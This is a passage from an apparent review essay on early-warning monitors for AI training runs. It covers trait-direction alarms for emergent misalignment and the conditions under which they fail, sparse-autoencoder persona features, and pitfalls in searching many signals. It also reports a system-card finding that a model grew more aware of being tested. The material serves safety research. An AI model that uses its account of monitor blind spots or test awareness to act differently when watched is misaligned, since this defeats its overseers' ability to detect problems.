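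| 256 sparse-autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Seven unrelated concepts | 36.9% | – | – |
| Seven random directions | 43.9% | – | – |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Drift size is how far the average activation has moved, in any direction. The PCA directions are those along which activations varied most during the calibration runs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent each activation with a few features from a larger set. The unrelated concepts include humour, formality and warmth.

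The unrelated concepts provide the fairest comparison because there were also seven of them and Nghiem and colleagues extracted them in much the same way. With them, the alarm missed 20 times as many dangerous checkpoints, so the meaning of the chosen directions matters, not just their number.

Training loss did worst, though it is related to misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) finetuned models on harmful data and found that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. But loss measures how well a model has learned its training data, so it also falls when a model learns school mathematics, and an overseer can't tell from the loss alone whether the data is making the model harmful.

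The main axis is the combination of traits that varied most across the calibration runs. It accounts for 78.6% of the variation and mostly reflects less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. However, two runs of the same Llama model ended at almost the same point on this axis even though one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. Their profiles across the seven traits differed.

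### How strong is the case against learned features?

The table makes learned features look weaker than they are. The autoencoder had only 256 features and trained for a few seconds on a small sample. With a different regressor (the model that predicts the misalignment rate from the signals), the same features had an AUROC of 0.975, so they ranked checkpoints nearly as well as the seven traits did. They still missed 41.9% of the dangerous checkpoints at the 6% threshold. Much of the gap therefore comes from where the threshold falls on new data rather than from a lack of information in the features.

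*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from a much larger autoencoder at OpenAI, with 2.1 million features of GPT-4o. The researchers took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most in misaligned models, added each one to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Changes in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

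The steering test is a good safeguard in such a large search, because a feature that only correlates with misalignment shouldn't cause it when added to an aligned model. But Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had models that showed it. When they ranked features using only the finetuning data, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, so an analyst might have found it without a misalignment test.

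They also report that the feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Each percentage comes from a separately finetuned model, so the results show that the feature is sensitive to small amounts of bad data, but not that it gives early warning within a run. If a model trained on 5% bad data never misbehaves, flagging it is a false alarm.

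The seven-trait monitor is also partly learned, because theory supplied the directions but the forest learned from labelled examples how to combine them. Nghiem and colleagues removed traits one at a time, using only calibration data. With just honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility, the monitor made the same decisions as with all seven traits, and with honesty alone it missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints.

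A poor choice of traits can still make the alarm unreliable. Another selection rule, also based only on calibration data, picked harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness. An alarm using those traits missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, including all of the Llama model's. Rankings of the traits by usefulness also barely agreed between models, with a median correlation of 0.04. Here, a team could use theory to find a useful group of signals, but not to decide which of them to rely on for a particular model.

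### Detection at the moment of change

The monitor gives almost no advance warning. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the measured change in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The median lead was zero steps and the mean was 0.4. The previous-token score gave much earlier warning of induction heads, but it tracks a component they depend on. Movement along the trait directions may be the misalignment itself, measured inside the network.

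Detection can still save work, because the monitor doesn't have to generate answers or have another model judge them. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to run the full behavioural test. Calibrating it for one model took 72 answers at each of 156 checkpoints, or about 11,200 answers. Not counting the finetuning, a team would save as much work as calibration took once it had skipped the test at 156 checkpoints where the monitor raised no alarm, equivalent to 12 runs of the same length.

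Its accuracy depends on the regressor as well as on the signals:

| Regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Ridge regression | 16.6% | 21.1% |

Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the last, and ridge regression fits a weighted sum. On the calibration data, all three regressors had nearly the same balanced accuracy and gradient boosting had the highest AUROC, so there was no clear reason to prefer the forest. A team that went by AUROC would have chosen gradient boosting and had almost six times as many false alarms on the test runs as with the forest. Nghiem and colleagues report all three results, but their headline figures come from the forest, which gave the most favourable results.

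### Harmless answers to the same prompts

All five false alarms came shortly before a run turned dangerous, so none came from a run that stayed safe. But there were only 12 safe runs, and all of them used the number sequences, which hardly changed the models' activations. An alarm that responded to any large change would not have gone off in those runs either.

Nghiem and colleagues therefore added a harder test. They had GPT-4o write safety-conscious answers to the prompts in a dataset whose original answers encourage reckless behaviour in extreme sports. They finetuned each model separately on the original and safe versions, with three seeds. Because any finetuning moves a model's activations, this control shows whether the alarm responds to the harm in the answers or just to finetuning itself.

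Training on the harmless answers caused large drift in two of the models, 72% as much as training on the reckless answers for Llama and 65% as much for Qwen. But at most 0.5% of the models' answers were misaligned after harmless training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after reckless training. Without refitting, the forest missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints (6.2%) and fired on 2 of 216 safe ones (0.9%). It did not fire on any of the 12 harmless runs at the end of training.

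This is good evidence that the monitor detects more than drift, although zero alarms in 12 runs is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 22% per run. The results also varied between models. The forest missed half the dangerous Qwen checkpoints, and with ridge regression the alarm fired on every safe Mistral checkpoint.

Nghiem and colleagues matched the prompts but don't report matching answer length, which can matter a lot. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) finetuned a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove its misalignment and stop it from coming back. But they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, further training on risky advice misaligned the model again.

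### Where the monitor fails

The monitor's accuracy depends on having enough dangerous examples to calibrate it. In one test, Nghiem and colleagues removed all three harmful-advice datasets from an enlarged calibration pool and tested the monitor on harmful advice. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. Removing the extreme-sports data as well raised this to 68.0%:

| Model | Dangerous calibration checkpoints left | Dangerous test checkpoints missed |
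|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3 | 100% |
| Mistral | 65 | 1.9% |
| Qwen | 0 | 100% |
| Gemma | 0 | 100% |

The failure on Qwen and Gemma was inevitable because a random forest averages the values in its training data, so it can't predict a rate higher than any it has seen. If no calibration checkpoint is above 6%, an alarm set at 6% can never fire. Mistral's result suggests that the dangerous examples don't need to resemble the new data closely, as long as there are enough of them. A team would have no examples of a kind of misalignment that nobody has yet produced.

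Transfer to new models was unpredictable. Nghiem and colleagues applied forests calibrated on the four smaller models to two models with 14 billion parameters. On Microsoft's Phi-4, the alarm caught all 49 dangerous checkpoints and fired on 7.4% of the safe ones. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, even though a smaller Qwen was among the calibration models. Ridge regression, the worst choice in the main test, missed only 34.5% of them. Recalibrating the forest on Qwen 14B's runs reduced the misses to 16.4%.

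Other changes to the set-up caused further problems:

- When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the monitor missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. The drift levelled off within 10 steps instead of about 60, and the old threshold was too high.
- When GPT-4.1 reworded the instructions used to extract the directions, misses rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.
- When finetuning started from a model that was already misaligned, the alarm never fired. It measures change since the start, so it can't detect a problem that was there from the beginning.

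False alarms during longer training were easier to reduce. In runs of 626 steps on harmless instructions, an alarm based on the main axis alone fired on about 69% of checkpoints. Adding the step number and the average drift per step cut this to between 0% and 2.8%, depending on the model, and the alarm still detected every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky advice. The same kind of classifier using all seven traits and the step number did worse on Llama, firing on 95% of the harmless checkpoints.

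In several of these cases, the signal still ranked checkpoints well (with full finetuning, for example, the AUROC was 0.93), but the threshold was wrong. As with Howe's grokking forecasters, a team can't discover this from the alarm alone.

### Looking for an earlier signal

Other studies of the timing suggest there should be time for a warning before misalignment appears. Schreiber and Goldstein finetuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two of the models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. In the runs that became misaligned, the model had done 93% of its learning of the coding task, on average, by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared.

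That figure probably makes misalignment seem to start later than it does. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if its difference from the secure-code copy wasn't statistically significant, so they could have missed a small early change. But Arnold and Lörch (2025), whom they cite, also found that alignment deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. Style or persona signals might therefore change first, but they would also change in many harmless runs.

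The earliest candidate signal comes from the first training step. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Nadaf measured the relative likelihood of an aligned and a misaligned answer to each of a set of unrelated prompts, and calculated how the first update would change it. The calculated changes correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes on each prompt up to 375 steps later.

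This signal can be used to forecast which prompts will change most, but not whether a run will go wrong. Insecure code framed as educational also shifted the balance towards misaligned answers. The first step on ordinary chat data even pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than the first step on insecure code did, so an alarm based on this signal would fire on harmless runs. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions after finetuning from the model's activations on each question beforehand. These predictions could help a team choose test questions, but not decide which run to stop.

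Nadaf's other experiments more strongly support choosing directions in advance. Before finetuning, Nadaf extracted a small set of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing them from the activations throughout finetuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These directions therefore help cause the misalignment, at least in this model. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that they affect only the broader misbehaviour.

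Signals taken from the weight updates have a weaker record. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) had reported a sudden turn in the path of the LoRA weights around the time misalignment began. Rao and colleagues looked for it again with the same measure,

cos(*v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ, *v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ),

where *v*ₜ is the list of LoRA weights at step *t*. The value is −1 if the weights move in a straight line, 0 if they turn at a right angle and 1 if they reverse. It spiked at about step 200 in the first round of training on risky advice, but Rao and colleagues saw no matching change in misalignment. (The misalignment scores they cite for this comparison come from a run with a larger set of LoRA weights, so the mismatch is less certain than it sounds.) In later rounds, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. The gradient norm also spiked near step 200, and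 Rao and colleagues considered that spike spurious.

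## Searching a dashboard: a discovery that held and patterns that mean nothing

Nghiem and colleagues could choose honesty and six other traits in advance because they knew what kind of misbehaviour they wanted to catch. Nobody can do that for a failure that no theory predicts. The best argument for searching a large dashboard is that it can reveal a problem, or the cause of one, that nobody would have thought to look for.

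### An unexpected gap in the loss

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Forking*, describe a failure of this kind. They had an AI agent repeatedly edit the training program of a small language model to lower its validation loss, the loss on text held out from training. The agent's additions included lookup tables that store learned vectors for pairs and triples of consecutive tokens. In a longer run on a small amount of text, the training and validation losses fell together until the program ran out of new text and started over. After that, the training loss kept falling while the validation loss stalled or rose, and the gap between them widened with each later pass.

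The team was logging statistics of the weights, gradients and optimizer updates, but there were too many to inspect by eye. To narrow them down, they trained the model four times with the same seed, changing how the text repeated. (A shard is one file of training text.)

| Training text | When repetition began | Gap between the losses |
|---|---|---|
| One shard, over and over | Step 338 | Opened sharply soon afterwards |
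| Two shards, over and over | Step 683 | Opened correspondingly later |
| Random documents from one shard | Possibly from the start | Grew gradually |
| 50 new batches, then the same 50 again | About every 100 steps | Opened during repeats, narrowed with new text |

A program then searched for signals that followed the same pattern. It mostly compared windows of readings, using the score

|average₁ − average₂| / *s*,

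where *s* is the standard deviation of all the readings in both windows, with a minimum value so that nearly constant signals don't get high scores. Averages of 1.0 and 1.3 with *s* = 0.4 score 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.5. To pass the whole screen, a signal had to:

- differ between steps 350 and 700 of the two-shard run, before and after repetition began;
- differ at step 350 between the one-shard run, which was already repeating text, and the two-shard run, which wasn't;
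- change more at step 350 in the one-shard run than in the run on random documents;
- follow the 100-step cycle in the last run;
- differ at step 350 of the one-shard run from its values both shortly before and shortly after.

Yu and colleagues call these rules exploratory heuristics, not significance tests, and they are fairly loose. A signal that simply rises throughout training can pass three of the five. It fails the two that compare different runs at the same step, so excluding such signals depended on the control runs.

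After merging duplicate curves, the team inspected the remaining signals by hand and settled on the updates to the lookup tables. The updates grew when repetition began in the one-shard run, grew later in the two-shard run, and rose and fell with the cycle in the last run. Disabling the tables removed the sudden gap and improved the final validation score from 1.68 to 1.08 bits per byte.

### Reproducing the failure

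The team then built a simpler model with a standard design, a different main optimizer and one table each for pairs and triples. The gap appeared again, but it stayed small without the tables. They also reproduced it in a 12-layer model of another design. But they chose the simpler model's learning rates to produce a clear gap, so the size of that gap doesn't show how bad the problem would be in an ordinary run.

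They also have a plausible explanation. A table gives the network a separate vector for a phrase such as "petting your", which makes it easy to memorize what followed that phrase in training. Suppose "cat" is the only word that follows the phrase in the training text. Each repetition then makes "cat" more likely and every other word less likely. If the probability of "dog" falls from 2% to 0.2%, the loss rises by 2.3 nats whenever "dog" is the right answer.

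One experiment supports this explanation particularly well. The team stopped training the model to predict what follows a random 2% of three-token phrases, but kept training it on all the others. During the second pass, the gap for the chosen phrases grew by 0.007 nats, compared with 1.018 nats when the model was trained on them as usual. For a similar group of phrases that the model still trained on, the gap grew by about 1.0 nats in both cases. The damage therefore seems to happen separately for each phrase.

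### What the search added to the loss curves

The loss curves had already shown that something was wrong and when it started. In the two-shard run, the loss alone also showed that the problem followed the repetition rather than the step number. The search added the location. It pointed to one component among many, so the team knew what to disable.

They might have found the component without the search. The agent had added the tables itself, so they were an obvious place to look. Disabling each of its ten additions in turn would also have worked, and would have taken ten short runs. The search would save more in a system with hundreds of candidates, or one where each test run takes a lot of compute.

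The failure was also more predictable than it first appears. Researchers already knew that language models can overfit repeated text, and Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 report of abrupt drops in training loss at the start of a new pass. The gap between training and validation loss revealed the problem, and a team could have decided in advance to watch it. Existing theory was less helpful for finding which part of this model made the problem so severe.

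### A random network that seems to detect sentiment

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and so found some that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a widely used language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers.

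The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and averaged the activations in each layer over each sentence. It then split the averages into principal components, the directions along which they varied most, and tested whether each one correlated with the review being positive or negative. Several components passed the usual 5% significance test, although the network had learned nothing. With so many tests, we should expect some to pass by chance. The paper deliberately left out any correction for multiple tests, and says these correlations would probably not survive one.

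A correction wouldn't remove the paper's other result. A simple classifier trained on the random network's activations predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it hadn't seen. This worked because even a random network gives "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, so information about the words remains in the activations. It would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to detect sentiment.

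Catching that error requires a null model. The paper compares real networks with 100 randomized ones that have the same architecture:

| Information the classifier looks for | Trained model | Better than a trivial guess | Better than the randomized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT | All layers | No layer |
| Parts of speech | BERT | All layers | Middle layers only |
| Location of places | Pythia 160M | All layers | Clearly so by the final layers |

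For locations, the randomized networks kept the trained word vectors, which explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude before any later layer had processed them.

If *B* is the number of null networks, the p-value for a signal is

(1 + number of null networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

Twenty null networks are enough to get a p-value below 5% for one signal, since 1/21 is 4.8%. But a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 signals requires a p-value of 0.00005, which takes at least 19,999 null networks. Running the whole search on each of 20 null networks and recording only the best score from each takes far less computing. The real network's best score then has to beat all 20 of those scores, which accounts for the size of the search.

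Random weights show what the architecture and input can produce without training, but someone monitoring a run will often learn more from partly trained checkpoints. If a classifier finds a "deception" direction equally well in checkpoints from long before the model shows any deceptive behaviour, that direction probably isn't a sign that the behaviour has begun.

Corrections and null models don't help when several explanations fit equally well. Suppose two heads each copy the same fact and the network needs only one. An analyst could build a complete explanation around either head, but a monitor on the first would miss the change if the network came to rely on the second. The paper argues that researchers need more targeted interventions to tell such explanations apart. It also exempts exploratory work from its standards because that work is meant to generate hypotheses.

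### Signals that also move in failed runs

A signal can exceed its value in a random network without helping to predict whether a run will succeed. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained four networks on addition modulo 9,973, using the same examples in different orders. LeDoux measured how much of the gradient depended on the order of the examples, and how evenly the output layer's weights were spread over different frequencies (spectral entropy, where 1 is perfectly even and 0 is a single frequency).

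| Order of examples | Final test accuracy | Share of gradient due to order | Output layer's spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 99.5% | 83% | 0.60 |
| Random, the same every epoch | 99.5% | 84% | 0.59 |
| Random, new every epoch | 0.30% | 87% | Little changed |
| Sorted by answer | 0.01% | 89% | 0.09 |

The share due to order is strikingly large in every run, and slightly larger in the two that failed. Spectral entropy could mislead an analyst even more. Its lowest value by far came from the network that did no better than guessing, but it also fell as the network generalized in the two successful runs. An analyst who saw only those two runs would probably take a low value as a sign of progress.

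Entropy in the input layer did better, staying high through most of both failed runs. But these measurements come from one seed, which LeDoux picked after preliminary runs because it took a typical time to generalize. They can rule out some simple alarms but are not enough to support a new one.

### One network, many circuits

Researchers often choose components to monitor by finding the circuit for a task, meaning the set of connections that seem to carry it out. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much the resulting circuit depends on the analyst's settings. The test used GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

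Mahale varied seven choices, including how to switch off a connection, how to score the result and how many connections to keep. Every option came from published software, and Mahale recorded the analysis plan in advance. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers performed the computation and how widely it was spread.

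Two randomly chosen analyses led to different conclusions 73% of the time. The most common conclusion, reached in 41% of analyses, was that the computation happened mainly in early layers. The next most common, at 28%, was that it happened in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Much of this disagreement arises because the circuits ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 connections. Comparing only circuits of equal size, and only by which layers mattered, reduces the disagreement to 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38% of the time, so the real ones contain some information about the network. But a team that used one such analysis to pick layers to monitor might well have picked different layers under other, equally sensible settings.

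Repeating the analysis on new samples of prompts wouldn't reveal the problem, because holding the sample fixed lowered the disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points, while holding the scoring method fixed lowered it by 14. Mahale studied only one model and one task, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

### AI agents that search for themselves

AI agents can now run such comparisons at low cost, and they can keep searching until they find something. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses. One hypothesis concerned whether trading volume had grown. Some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares, and that choice alone explained 95% of the variance in their answers.

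Written reviews by other AIs hardly reduced the agents' disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it a lot, but mainly because they copied those reports. So if several agents agree that a signal gives early warning, a team needs to know whether those agents worked independently.

An AI agent's instructions also affect its conclusions. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, telling some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and others to look for ways to support it. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses as unsound. Among those it accepted, the share supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the most leading instructions than with the most sceptical. Asking an agent to "find the signal that predicted this transition" is also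 a leading instruction.

An agent's report may not reveal how many analyses it tried. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) look for "silent decisions", choices that appear in an agent's code but not in its write-up. Unlike a human analyst's abandoned ideas, these usually leave a record, so a team that saves every script and prompt can at least count the signals an agent tested.

Agents can also choose signals during training and act on them. In *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes one program to measure the run and another to update the weights, and can rewrite both as training proceeds. In one run it made about 100 decisions. In another, it traced 17 of 18 gradient spikes to one component and gave each weight matrix its own clipping limit.

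This can work well when problems recur. Bai and colleagues inserted four stretches of random images and labels into an image network's training data without telling the agent. The first two stretches lowered test accuracy by 50 and 66 points. The agent then wrote a rule that held back batches with unusually high loss. After some tuning, the third stretch lowered accuracy by 12 points and the fourth didn't lower it at all. Like developers who tune monitors for loss spikes, the agent had several chances to learn from its mistakes.

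It is much harder to learn from such a run whether a signal would work as an alarm elsewhere. The agent keeps changing the signals, so there is no fixed rule whose false alarm rate we could measure. It also changes the training in response to the signals, so, as with rollbacks, nobody sees what would have happened without the change. Most of the experiments ran only once.

### Comparing features between checkpoints

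Developers already search for internal changes in frontier models. Anthropic's safety report, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), compares the final model with an early checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. The team used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations in a middle layer into features, and checked that it also worked on other checkpoints. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased on each of several sets of prompts. Feature numbers in the report run past one million, so the search was probably very large.

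A feature for "fake or suspicious content" increased most on artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, and one for "machine-generated text" came ninth. The top ten also included features for document formatting, word fragments and two kinds of code. On ordinary chat questions, the largest increases were mostly in features for chat formatting. Many of the largest changes therefore wouldn't matter to an overseer, and someone has to decide which do. A language model labelled most of the features, but staff labelled the ones of special interest, including the two about fake text.

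Anthropic took the increase as a sign that the model had become more aware of being tested. The model had also begun to say more often that it was being tested, which supported this interpretation. The team measured the features on these prompts before the model had written anything, so the increase couldn't simply reflect its own remarks. However, the scenarios closely resembled ones used in training, so the features might have grown partly because the model had become familiar with that kind of scenario.

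To test whether the features affected behaviour, the team suppressed them along with ten other directions they suspected were related. Suppressing some of the directions raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to as much as 8–9% on 100 prompts. Suppressing ten random features with equal strength produced no misaligned actions, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. But the effect depended on the scenario, and the rate stayed at zero in a set about financial crimes. In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

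The search also found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that changed, but Anthropic does not treat this as proof that there were none. The comparison used only two checkpoints from one training process, so it can't show how often such features would grow in a model that had no problem.

### Testing what a search finds

Testing on new seeds is the simplest protection against coincidence. Suppose a team has five runs with a transition and five without, and searches 25,600 signals for any that separate the two groups perfectly. A useless signal has a 1 in 252 chance of being higher in every run with the transition than in any run without it, and the same chance of being lower. On average, about 203 useless signals will pass, even if the signals are correlated. If the team then tests those 203 on ten new runs, requiring a difference in the same direction, fewer than one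 should pass again. This only works if the team sets the new runs aside before the search and doesn't adjust the signals after seeing them.

Checking new seeds won't filter out a pattern that appears in every network, so the team also needs to repeat the entire search on a null model.

The next step is to intervene on the component and compare the effect with that of an equally strong random intervention. This can show that the component helps cause the event, but a cause doesn't always provide a good alarm signal. Yu and colleagues trained their lookup tables normally for one pass and then froze them. The gap between training and validation loss still grew, because the rest of the network could keep using the stored vectors to memorize the text. An alarm based on the size of the tables' updates, the signal that had led to the discovery, would have missed this growth because the frozen tables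 received no updates.

The last step is therefore to freeze the signal, its threshold and the definition of the event, then measure both error rates on runs that weren't used in the search. Howe's spectral probe, which had given the longest warning in its study, failed this test. Yu and colleagues haven't run this test on the table updates, but their discovery doesn't depend on it, because they were looking for the cause of a failure they could already see.
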